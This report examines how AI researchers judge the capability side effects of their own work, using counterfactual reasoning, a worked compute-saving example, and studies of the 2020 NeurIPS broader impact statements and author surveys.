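# How AI researchers judge their own work's contribution to capabilities: impact statements and self-assessment

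## What a capability side effect is and why authors are asked to judge it

Some AI researchers judge the effects of their own work because a conference requires it. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, began to require a broader impact statement, a section in which authors discuss their paper's possible good and bad consequences for society. Others do it unprompted, in appendices, blog posts and company reports. In this report, a self-assessment is any judgement that authors make about the effects of their own work. Research on AI safety, which means roughly keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, may also make those systems more capable. This effect is especially awkward for safety researchers because many of them took up the subject out of fear of what very capable systems might do.

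### Capability side effects

A capability side effect is an increase in what AI systems can do that results from research done for another purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for safety researchers, call it a "capabilities externality". Their examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They imagine a researcher who tries to improve a model's score on a safety measure and might end up with a model that is safer but no more intelligent, or one that is safer because it is better at everything. Only the second result includes a capability side effect, and the safety score alone may not show which one the researcher got.

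Truthfulness is one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples. A team that makes a chatbot more truthful by improving its accuracy has plainly made it more capable. If the team works instead on honesty, or on calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen), the side effect should be smaller. Another of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. They argue that users prefer smarter models, so training a model towards users' preferences can amount to making it smarter. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper about learning from specialised human feedback, likewise concedes in an appendix that better modelling of human judgements may add to the capabilities of state-of-the-art systems.

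Advances in capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, the general training a model receives before anyone adapts it to a task, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore decline to call capability good or bad in itself, and ask researchers to report a method's effects on both safety and capabilities. So an author who admits a capability side effect is admitting a harm only if more capable AI arriving sooner is dangerous, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

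### What would have happened anyway

The size of a side effect depends on the work's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, uses the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The bystander revives the patient but damages the patient's spine. The paramedics would have achieved a full recovery, so although the bystander directly saved a life, the counterfactual effect was a spinal injury.

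Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same work anyway, and how soon. The standard example is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. Had the surgeon chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post, so the surgeon's counterfactual effect is well below a hundred lives. The argument is easy to overuse, as 80,000 Hours, one of its promoters, acknowledged in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It gave the idea less weight than before, partly because a skilled job that one person turns down often stays empty for lack of a suitable substitute.

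A common mistake in making this comparison is to remove one actor and assume everyone else would have acted the same way. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay about charities, describes a case in which one charity spends $1 million on bed nets and a foundation adds $400,000 because of that commitment. Without the charity, the foundation would have spent its money on something else. A correct estimate of the charity's impact must include that change of plan, and the same holds for rival research teams.

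### An invented case with numbers

Suppose a safety team, while working on something else, finds a method that cuts the computing power ("compute") needed to train a model by 10%. Half of all developers adopt it. Another team would have published the same method six months later.

If developers are of equal size, the average saving across the field is half of 10%, or 5%. After six months the world would have had the method regardless. The counterfactual effect is therefore an average saving of 5% for six months. Multiplying the three numbers gives a total that makes cases comparable:

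0.10 (saving) × 0.5 (adoption) × 0.5 (years of head start) = 0.025

That is 2.5% of what the field spends on training compute in one year. Each assumption affects this figure, some of them greatly. An author who ignored the rival team and counted three years of use would have reported 15%, six times as much.

| Change to the base case | Average saving | How long it lasts | Total, as a share of one year's training compute |
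|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6 months | 2.5% |
| Every developer adopts the method | 10% | 6 months | 5% |
| One developer in ten adopts it | 1% | 6 months | 0.5% |
| The rival team is one month behind | 5% | 1 month | 0.4% |
| The rival team is two years behind | 5% | 2 years | 10% |
| The rival's version would have saved only 8% | 5%, then 1% | 6 months, then until someone closes the gap | 2.5%, plus 1% for each further year |

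Uncertainty about when the rival will publish can substantially change the estimate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the other team publishes after six months and a 20% chance that nobody does for three years. The expected head start is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 year, and the expected total doubles to 5%. More than half of that total comes from the unlikely case. An author who considers only the most likely case ("they were about to publish") will get half the correct figure.

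The 5% average assumes that the half of developers who adopt the method own half of the field's compute. If they own 90% of it, the average saving is 9%. Slow adoption doesn't change the total of 2.5% if developers take a year to adopt the method and would have taken a year with the rival's paper too. The effect just has a lower peak and lasts longer.

None of this yet measures how much more capable AI becomes. A developer who needs 10% less compute for the same result can get the equivalent of 11% more compute from the same budget. If leading developers were tripling their training compute every year, their compute would grow by that 11% in about five weeks. For six months, an adopter that spends the saving on larger training runs would therefore be about five weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and then the lead would disappear. An adopter that keeps the money instead gains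 no capability.

The sum also leaves out what the rival team does next. If losing the race frees the team to finish another efficiency method six months early, that gain should be counted too. If the team instead drops a version that would have saved 12%, then after the first six months the field saves slightly less compute than it would have without the original paper.

The last problem with this case is harder to fix with better numbers, because individual counterfactual effects need not add up to the joint effect. The safety team can correctly say that its paper made a difference of 2.5%, and the rival team can correctly say that its own work made no difference, since the method came out without it. But if both had held back and a third team would have needed three years, the two teams together account for 15%. A field can therefore move quickly because of what its members do, even if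 each of them is replaceable. The 2026 essay *What just happened?* makes this criticism of alignment researchers at the leading AI companies, arguing that the "someone else" who would have done each researcher's work was largely another member of the same group.

### Two questions that look like one

Whether research could harm society and whether it makes AI more capable are separate questions, and much of the evidence on self-assessment concerns only the first. In its mandatory checklist for 2026 submissions, NeurIPS asks whether the paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts. Its examples of negative impacts include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions about particular groups and breaches of privacy. The code of ethics in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook has eight headings for harms that authors should consider, including discrimination and environmental damage. None of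 them covers a general gain in capability, and the one called "safety" concerns technology that could injure or kill people.

NeurIPS goes further and excuses some authors from discussing the subject. Its checklist guidance says that authors who improve generative models may properly mention deepfakes, but that authors need not point out that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" would let people train deepfake models faster. NeurIPS gave the same exemption in 2022, alongside a warning that foundational research can still have societal impacts. The hypothetical compute-saving method more or less falls under the exemption. It might even count in the authors' favour, because the 2026 guidance lists making machine learning more efficient as a possible way to mitigate harm.

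Research can also be harmful without advancing general capabilities much. A system that recognises people in a crowd by their walk may seriously threaten privacy but add almost nothing to what AI can do in general.

Researchers who write in an optimisation paper that they foresee no societal consequences are following the instructions, and have not denied a capability gain. Conference statements can show how much effort authors give to an unwelcome question about their own work, and how hard they look for bad news. Applying that evidence to the capability question is an inference, and it is weakened by the difference in incentives. Most machine-learning authors advertise a capability gain in the abstract, while a safety researcher may see it as a drawback to explain away.

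### Why ask the authors

The case for asking authors to judge their own work began with concern about harm. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained in *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted in 2018, that computer scientists view their work through "rose-colored glasses". They said that papers and grant proposals promise benefits to society but leave out the harms, as if medical researchers wrote about treatments and never about side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that authors discuss negative impacts as rigorously as positive ones. Some might object that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology, but they replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they claim a benefit. That reply seems right, but it shows only that authors should take equal care in predicting benefits and harms, and they may still be unable to predict either accurately.

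Authors also know things that others do not. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point to their technical expertise and close knowledge of their own research, which help them foresee applications and spot limitations. Authors also know about the work before regulators or the public do. But a statement that accompanies a conference submission comes when the project is over, so authors can still change what they release and how, but can no longer choose a different project.

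This expertise is uneven for capability side effects. In the invented case, the authors are the best source for the 10% because they ran the experiments. They don't have to rely on opinion, since they can follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to safety researchers and test whether a method also raises scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The authors can make an informed guess about adoption. But they may know no more than anyone else in the field about the rival team's schedule, and the whole counterfactual effect depends on that schedule.

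### Why doubt their answers

Authors' careers, funding and often their sense of having spent their years well depend on the work they are judging. Prunkl and colleagues describe the pressure to stress benefits, and expect it to push authors towards minor risks that threaten neither their own interests nor their employer's. Commercial laboratories have a further reason to play risks down, because admitting them may reduce sales or invite a lawsuit. Authors are also short of time before a deadline, and writing the impact statement takes time away from the paper. Few computer scientists are trained in forecasting social effects. Prunkl and colleagues recount an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list their projects' risks in a grant application. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, none addressed future effects on society, and in interviews they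 said they had felt "out of their depth".

Motivated reasoning, which psychologists have studied in many experiments, is reasoning that people steer towards a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. They may cite true facts and make sound points, but they examine unwelcome evidence much more critically than welcome evidence.

Researchers can easily follow this tendency by arguing that their work is replaceable. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a short proposal for a study of the problem, reports a rough consensus among safety researchers that they need not worry much about advancing capabilities. Its author thinks the best argument for this view is that someone else will probably do the same work, likely within six months. The author mostly agrees, and recalls giving up ambitious capability projects only to see others carry them out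 soon afterwards. But the author also suspects that the consensus may rest on motivated reasoning and groupthink, since people who want to continue their research have a motive to accept the argument and, as far as the author knew, nobody had examined it systematically. The author's recollection is weak evidence for short delays, because people are more likely to remember an abandoned idea that a rival made famous than one that nobody took up.

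The claim "someone else would have done it" also lowers both the estimate of the effect and the author's blame for it. The psychology paper *If not me, then who?* presents a model of how people assign responsibility, which predicts that they hold a person more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. An author who expects to answer for a side effect therefore has a motive to believe that someone else would soon have done the same work.

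Bias can also inflate the estimate. Researchers like to think that their work matters, and one who is proud of a method may overestimate how many developers will adopt it. The same researcher may then tell a funder that the whole field will use the method, but write in an impact statement that its effect on capabilities is marginal. Both statements can be true if a rival was close to developing a similar method, but then most of the benefit promised to the funder would also have arrived without the researcher's work.

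## The 2020 NeurIPS rule and how much effort authors gave it

### The proposal behind the rule

The NeurIPS rule followed a proposal from the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Hecht and colleagues, who belonged to the academy, wanted peer reviewers to demand evidence for every impact that authors claimed, with citations to research or reputable news outlets. As a modest starting point, they suggested that authors address any harm relevant to their paper that the media had reported widely.

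They wanted reviewers to reject papers that misrepresented their impacts, such as a paper on predicting illness from people's social media posts that mentions earlier diagnosis but leaves out the loss of privacy. But they would still publish a paper that its authors and reviewers expected to do more harm than good. Researchers who chose harmful projects would face the consequences later, when they applied for a job, tenure or promotion. They were stricter about grants, arguing that taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them.

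Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to shirk the task by copying "boilerplate" from paper to paper. They discouraged this, but thought even boilerplate would be better than saying nothing.

The ACM later disbanded the academy. Matthews complained in *Embracing Critical Voices*, an editorial in the ACM's magazine, that the ACM had paid the proposal too little attention. The editorial names NeurIPS among the conferences that had applied the proposal.

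### What NeurIPS asked for

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every submission to include a statement of the work's "potential broader impact", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, first said the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers. The programme chairs later asked for the statement in the submission, so reviewers could read it.

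Two parts of the official guidance seem to conflict. In the call for papers, the chairs warned that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for instance if its methods reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to injure people. But in its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) said it would not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section.

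The review form largely resolves the conflict. In NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), the chairs asked reviewers whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, and reviewers could answer yes, no or partially. The chairs asked separately whether the research itself raised ethical concerns. Reviewers were to flag a paper that did, but leave the concern out of their score. If the area chair, who oversaw the reviewers, shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would also read the paper. NeurIPS could therefore reject a paper because the research was unethical, but not because of a poor statement alone.

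This is roughly the reverse of what Hecht and colleagues had proposed. Under their scheme, authors risk rejection for being evasive, but not for admitting to harm, even serious harm. At NeurIPS, authors risked very little by being evasive, and being candid might give a reviewer a reason to flag the paper. Few papers got into trouble this way, but authors still had an incentive to say less.

NeurIPS also let some authors opt out by stating only that the question did not apply or that they foresaw no consequences. They could do this if their work was "very theoretical" or so general that they foresaw no particular application. NeurIPS supplied theorists with the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" and gave other authors an outline with gaps to fill in for the benefits, the harms and the results of a system failure.

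For further help, NeurIPS referred authors to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, blog posts by outsiders and a single example in a published paper. One of the blog posts was *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, an unofficial guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, who wrote it, hoped that practice in assessing impacts would eventually teach machine-learning researchers more about governing technology. They included sample statements they had written for earlier NeurIPS papers, according to ACM IUI, a user-interface conference that recommends the guide. The statement didn't count towards the eight-page limit, so space was not an obstacle.

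Researchers disagreed about the rule from the start. Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher in Toronto, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues", VentureBeat reported. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, expected it to make researchers more reflective. Joe Redmon, who helped create a widely used system for detecting objects in images, said during the debate that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of the dangers he saw in it.

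Commenters also discussed the rule on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where Ofer (2020) quoted the new wording in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. One expected that at worst some papers would gain "extra fluff sections", but still considered the rule a small win. Another predicted that without guidance on how to analyse consequences, people would "think of wildly different things", which is more or less what happened. Some authors covered only technical effects on their own field, some considered only the next six months, and others wrote about whether anyone could reproduce their results.

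### The ethics review

Ethics review is a separate reading of flagged papers by people appointed to judge their ethical risks. In 2020, a flagged paper reached these advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. Prunkl and colleagues, citing an analysis by the programme chairs, report that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revise the broader impact section or remove problematic data. Prunkl and colleagues do not say what happened to the other two.

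The chairs counted 9,467 full submissions, according to Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020), so the 13 papers that reached the advisers were about one in 730. Other submissions may have been ethically troubling too, because papers with weak technical reviews dropped out before the advisers could see them. The outcomes also suggest that reviewers referred only fairly clear cases. At least 11 of the 13 papers ended in rejection or compulsory changes, so the advisers might well have found fault with more papers if they had seen more.

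The conditional acceptances also qualify the promise that no paper would be rejected for its statement alone. Once reviewers had flagged a paper, its acceptance could depend on a better statement. For the thousands of papers that nobody flagged, authors had little to lose by writing a weak statement.

### Opt-outs and length

The best evidence on what authors did comes from *AI Ethics Statements*, in which Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. To find the opt-outs, they assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a genuine attempt, then read the remaining 361 and sorted them by hand.

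Many of the short statements were hard to classify. Some authors implied that the question did not apply but then mentioned real-world uses of their method. Others wrote that the method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. Ashurst and colleagues marked 74 statements as ambiguous and, on balance, counted 45 of them as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185 opt-outs, or 10% of all papers. The total would have been 140 (7%) if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, and 214 (11%) if they had counted all of them.

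The count of opt-outs depends more on the 60-word cutoff, because authors can use 61 words or more to say they foresee no consequences. The cutoff can only have made the count too low. Another 176 papers had statements of 60 words or fewer that Ashurst and colleagues accepted as attempts. Together with the opt-outs, they make up 19% of the proceedings.

The subject of the paper made a large difference:

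| Subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social Aspects of Machine Learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers, including other areas | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimization account for about 17% of the papers but more than 40% of the opt-outs, roughly what one would expect if most authors used the exemption as NeurIPS intended. Employers seem to have mattered less. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers with only academic authors and 7% for papers with only industry authors, though the industry figure represents just eight papers.

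The median statement was 138 words long, about one paragraph. The mean was higher, at 169, because a few statements were very long. The shortest were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing the model's ethical implications. Authors who did not opt out wrote 184 words on average. The one example NeurIPS had recommended was 191 words long, so authors may have taken it as a guide to length.

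Length also reflects things other than effort. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States and 135 when they all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of writing in a second language may partly explain this difference. They treat length as a measure of engagement, but they added in the 2022 conference version of their paper that word counts don't measure content or quality. A long statement may be padded, but a very short one is decent evidence of little effort, at least where the authors had something to discuss.

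These figures describe only accepted papers, which were about a fifth of the 9,467 full submissions. Statements in rejected papers may have been written with less care or just as much, and the proceedings do not show which. Authors could also revise their statements between submission and the final deadline in October.

### What authors said about the task

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked authors how long they had spent thinking about their impact statements, which word counts cannot show. They worked at Element AI, a company in Montreal, and circulated an anonymous online survey through email lists, research chat groups and social media. Fifty people answered, of whom 37 (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

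Most of these authors treated the statement as a small job. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it and, by Ashurst and colleagues' account of the survey, just under half spent less than one. Most (83.8%) wrote it with their co-authors and without outside help. Almost half said that it was not challenging, although Prunkl and colleagues call predicting the social effects of a new technology notoriously difficult even for specialists. Many of them had probably set themselves an easier task than predicting those effects, though their papers may have been unusually easy to assess.

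More than 75% of the authors believed that NeurIPS had not considered the statements at all. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate, yet 43.2% were confident or very confident that theirs was. These two groups must overlap, so at least a quarter of the authors were confident they had met a standard they considered unclear. Since so few thought that anyone had used the statements, some may have been confident only because they assumed the standard was low.

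A few comments were openly dismissive. One author admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it", and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels". Others said they were not qualified to judge the broader impact of their work. But some supporters of the rule said thinking the question through was the most valuable part of the exercise.

The percentages are less precise than they look because only 37 people answered. 83.8% is 31 authors, and 43.2% is 16. Even if Abuhamad and Rheault had drawn those 37 at random, the share of confident authors in the whole conference could plausibly be between 29% and 59%. But people chose whether to answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in ethics or unusually annoyed by the rule. The two groups would bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was more common.

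The survey probably reached a disproportionate number of successful authors. Most respondents who spent less than an hour on their statement reported that NeurIPS had accepted their submissions, whereas the conference accepted only about one paper in five. Some may have submitted several papers, which would explain part of the gap. Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors as a whole, and they warn that the sample is small.

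The survey shows that some NeurIPS authors rushed their statements, but not what share of them did. Their reasons included doubt that the statements counted and a belief that theoretical work was too far from any application. The survey also shows that a paper with a rushed statement could still be accepted.

### Were the statements perfunctory?

Authors may have written the 2020 statements as a routine duty, with as little effort as possible. Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer, although the conference's papers have eight pages of technical content. Nearly one in five had at most 60 words. The survey also suggests that authors put in little effort, though it is weak evidence.

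The theory papers are the best evidence against the idea that authors wanted to do as little as possible. NeurIPS had told authors that they could declare the question inapplicable if their work was very theoretical, and a ready-made sentence was available for doing so. Yet 75% of the papers in the theory category contained something more. Since every opt-out had between 2 and 60 words, the theory statements that did not opt out must have averaged roughly 136 to 155 words, compared with 184 for all such statements across the conference.

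But the 75% figure overstates how many authors volunteered. The theory category included control theory and game theory, which can have obvious applications, so NeurIPS had not excused everyone in it. Reviewers also had to mark whether the statement was adequate, and a cautious author might have written a paragraph to be safe. Others may have welcomed the extra space to advertise their work. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some authors confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, where funders mostly want to hear about benefits, and the statements did tend to focus on benefits.

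Some authors may opt out after careful thought rather than out of laziness. Someone who has proved a bound on the running time of an abstract algorithm, for example, may have nothing useful to report, and a sentence saying so is more honest than a paragraph of speculation about medicine and self-driving cars. A short statement is more suspicious when its author plainly had something to discuss, such as a risk that the statement mentions but doesn't explain.

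"Perfunctory" therefore fits some of the statements, probably a large minority. Most authors did more than the minimum, though usually not much more. An hour or two may be enough time to list some familiar harms, but it is not enough to estimate a counterfactual effect.

### The failures that Prunkl and colleagues expected

Prunkl and colleagues listed six ways in which an impact requirement could go wrong. Statements might be of poor quality, and the exercise might trivialise ethics by giving the impression that a paragraph could cover it. Researchers might resent the task, or even responsible research in general. Authors and readers might feel falsely reassured. The conference might send unintended messages, such as that ethics is an afterthought or that individual technical researchers are the best judges of their own work. The research community might also split into hostile camps.

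Ashurst and colleagues found evidence of both poor quality and trivialisation in the statements themselves. For poor quality, they pointed to the wide variation in length, the opt-outs and the emphasis on positive impacts. Their evidence for trivialisation is weaker because it is mainly the large number of very short statements. An author may write little because the subject seems too hard to cover in a paragraph.

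Resentment appears in the survey, though not in the statements. One respondent called the requirement another burden on "already overworked researchers", and there was some backlash on social media too. The survey also hints at the afterthought problem, since one respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma" as authors borrowed from earlier papers, which is close to the boilerplate that Hecht and colleagues had foreseen. The survey shows disagreement but not hostile camps. Of the 50 respondents, 56% thought that "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement and 44% thought it was right. False reassurance is harder to detect, because a researcher would have to compare what readers believed after reading a statement with what later happened.

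The match between prediction and outcome is less impressive than it looks, because Prunkl and colleagues finished their paper in February 2021, after the conference, and already knew that referees had complained on social media about the quality of the statements. Ashurst was an author of both papers and of the unofficial guide, so the same small group advised authors, predicted how the rule might fail and checked the results. An independent team might have started with a different list of failures. The overlap doesn't make the counts wrong, and Ashurst and colleagues released their data so others could check them.

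Prunkl and colleagues attributed some of the likely problems to NeurIPS, which had not explained precisely what the statements were for. The purpose might have been to catch unethical research, to inform policymakers or just to make authors think. But clearer instructions would have risked producing boilerplate, as very prescriptive guidance tends to do. Prunkl and colleagues suggested awarding prizes for good statements and giving the statements a larger role in peer review. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked their respondents what would have helped them most, 92% wanted examples. By the end of 2020 there were nearly 1,900 statements that could serve as examples, but NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist the following year.

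## What the 2020 statements said about capability gains

In their 2020 impact statements, authors wrote a good deal about making AI more capable, but mostly listed it as a benefit. The most detailed evidence comes from *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021). The researchers read the conference's statements in random order, grouping passages into themes and revising the themes as they read. They stopped after 300 statements, when they were learning little from each new one, and counted how many of the 300 touched on each theme.

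The random order makes the 300 a fair sample of the nearly 1,900 statements, with a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. The sorting is a bigger source of doubt. Nanayakkara read the statements and all three authors discussed the groupings, but they report no test of whether other readers would sort the passages the same way.

### Capability gains as benefits

Four of the themes come close to "capability", though none has that name. They are efficiency (doing a task with less time, computing power or other resources), generalisability (working on more kinds of data or task), accuracy, and democratisation (putting a technology within reach of more people). The table compares them with three themes about effects on society.

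| Theme | Share of statements | How authors usually presented it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | As a benefit |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | As a harm, or as a problem the work could reduce |
| Privacy | 19.3% | As a harm, or as something the work could protect |
| Generalisability | 15.3% | As a benefit |
| Accuracy | 12.7% | As a benefit |
| Labour | 6.3% | As lost jobs, or as higher productivity |
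| Democratisation | 5.7% | As a benefit |

Many statements mentioned several themes, so adding the shares would count some statements twice. The share that mentioned at least one of the four capability themes must lie between 30% and 64%. Efficiency was the most common type of impact overall. Its lead over bias may be due to chance, but it came up almost five times as often as labour.

Some authors explained why a capability gain would be good for society, for example because faster training saves money or energy. Others described only the technical gain, as if efficiency needed no justification. This still happens. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) justifies its answer to the conference's question about societal impacts with a one-line description of its technical contribution.

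One team in the 2020 sample found a way to pool volunteers' computers, and wrote that it would let researchers "train models on the scale currently available only to large corporations". They meant this as a benefit, but someone who worries about rapid AI progress would probably call it a harm, since it lets more groups build large models.

A few authors saw a downside to greater capability. One team thought its method could extend existing algorithms to more applications, but considered this a serious privacy concern. Another warned that cheaper devices for running neural networks could worsen surveillance, and a third warned that easier image generation could help people make harmful deepfakes. These harms all come from particular uses of the technology, and none of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote describes faster progress in AI as a harm in itself.

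The analysts counted only selected themes, so some authors may have raised that point in statements the analysts did not quote. Such remarks would most likely fall under a theme about timing, which covers 31 statements (10.3%). It includes remarks about whether effects would be immediate or distant, and about how the work might bring some outcome forward. The analysts did not count the remarks about speeding things up separately, and the outcome could be a medical treatment rather than more powerful AI. At most 31 statements in this theme therefore raised the point, and probably fewer.

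In an earlier, smaller study, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 papers that authors had posted online before the conference. They criticized some authors for confusing technical advances with positive impact and treating the statement as a "sales pitch". In one example, the authors proposed applying their method in robotics, a field they thought had the potential of "revolutionizing technology in the unprecedented way".

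Boyarskaya and colleagues also found good practice, such as authors who admitted uncertainty or discussed the risks of their own safeguards. They give no counts, so their examples don't establish how common any of these practices were. Some authors may have revised their statements before publication.

### The same gains in ordinary papers

Machine-learning authors were used to presenting capability as a virtue long before NeurIPS asked for impact statements. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all before the rule. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and marked every property the authors presented as desirable.

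Performance came up in 96% of the 100 papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%. Ninety-eight papers did not mention possible harm, although some of them dealt with identifying people in images or swapping faces in video. One paper mentioned a possible harm without discussing it, and one discussed possible harm.

The rule therefore seems to have made a difference, since many authors in 2020 wrote about bias, privacy and other harms. Nanayakkara and colleagues draw the same conclusion from an earlier version of these results. The comparison is rough, though, because highly cited papers are not typical, and the readers of the older papers looked at several sections of each, whereas an impact statement is usually one paragraph. The difference between 84% and 30% for efficiency does not mean that authors had stopped caring about it.

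The older papers explain why authors listed capability gains as benefits. The authors had just advertised the same gains in their abstracts, and they could list them sincerely, without trying to hide a harm.

The claims about efficiency deserve more suspicion. Several authors in 2020 wrote that their methods would save energy or cut AI's carbon footprint. But Birhane and colleagues found that only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued needing few resources. More often, authors meant that people could use larger models or more data for the same cost. Birhane and colleagues compare this to Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently often increases its total use. If developers spend the savings on larger training runs, the environmental benefit disappears and capabilities increase instead. However, the study examined what authors wrote and didn't measure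 what developers did with the savings.

### Counting positive and negative words

Ashurst and colleagues tried to measure the balance of positive and negative content in all 1,898 statements. They used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to list synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation", then counted how often these words appeared, excluding negated uses.

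The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation", at 1.3 and 0.6 per statement. One in five statements contained no synonym of "negative".

Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a "crude proxy". An author who writes that a method could be useful in hospitals probably means this as a benefit, but may use no positive word. A promise to reduce the negative effects of biased data would count as negative, though it describes a benefit. "False positive", the technical term for a false alarm, could count as positive. NeurIPS had also told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, so some of the words may just repeat the instructions.

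Benefits that are not explicitly labelled as positive and promises to reduce harm both make the statements look more negative than they are, so the tilt towards benefits may be larger than 4.6 to 3.6. Capability gains are especially easy to miss, because an author can praise a method's speed and accuracy for a whole paragraph without using a synonym of "positive".

Ashurst and colleagues also listed the 30 most frequent words that they considered related to societal impacts. The list includes "privacy", "fairness" and "safety", but no words that refer to the pace of AI progress.

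### Arguments that the work does no harm

Some authors argued that their work was too theoretical to have consequences. Nanayakkara and colleagues found this argument, or a hint of it, in 9% of the statements. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote one statement that the paper is "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". NeurIPS had explicitly allowed this answer, and some authors still gave it after the 2020 rule ended. *How to Boost Any Loss Function* (2024) answers "not applicable" with the sole justification "Our paper is a theory paper".

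But in another 10% of the 2020 statements, authors called their work theoretical and still named possible or indirect consequences, such as better tools for protecting private information. Authors who called their work theoretical were thus about evenly divided over whether it could affect society, though some of their papers may have been closer to an application than others.

Other authors argued that they had only improved existing technology. Biggs and colleagues, whose method builds 3D models of people from ambiguous images, discussed possible misuse but added that the method "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning". They thought their improvement was unlikely to make matters worse because anyone could already misuse the existing technology. This resembles the replaceability argument some safety researchers make about their own work, but the substitute is an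 existing tool rather than a rival researcher.

A third group placed the responsibility on users. One of the preprints acknowledged that the work could do good or harm but said "it really depends on the motivation of the users". Boyarskaya and colleagues object that such authors attribute bad intentions to users and never to developers. Holding users responsible makes some sense for a tool that is dangerous only when misused. It makes much less sense for a capability side effect, because researchers who build on a method can speed up AI without any bad motive.

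Many statements also listed benefits and then closed with a short caveat. After describing the potential benefits of their method, one team conceded that any reinforcement learning method "runs the risk of being applied to military activities". This caveat applies equally to every other paper on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether this method makes military use easier.

Some authors also judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks. One team wrote that the positive impact of its foundational research on public datasets "far outweighs" the risks further downstream. Nobody can check such a claim unless the authors say how large they think the benefits and risks are.

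### Do small improvements add up?

The argument that a paper only improves what exists is the most relevant to capabilities and the easiest to test. Suppose ten papers each describe a way to train a model with 10% less computing power. Each team can truthfully call its contribution modest. But if the savings are independent, a developer who adopts all ten methods needs only 35% of the original compute, so the same budget pays for nearly three times as much training.

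In practice, the savings from separate improvements overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with different components and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also measured the whole step from an LSTM, an older type of language model, to a modern transformer, the type behind GPT-3 and its successors. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. With a similar degree of overlap, the ten imaginary papers would together roughly double what a budget can buy.

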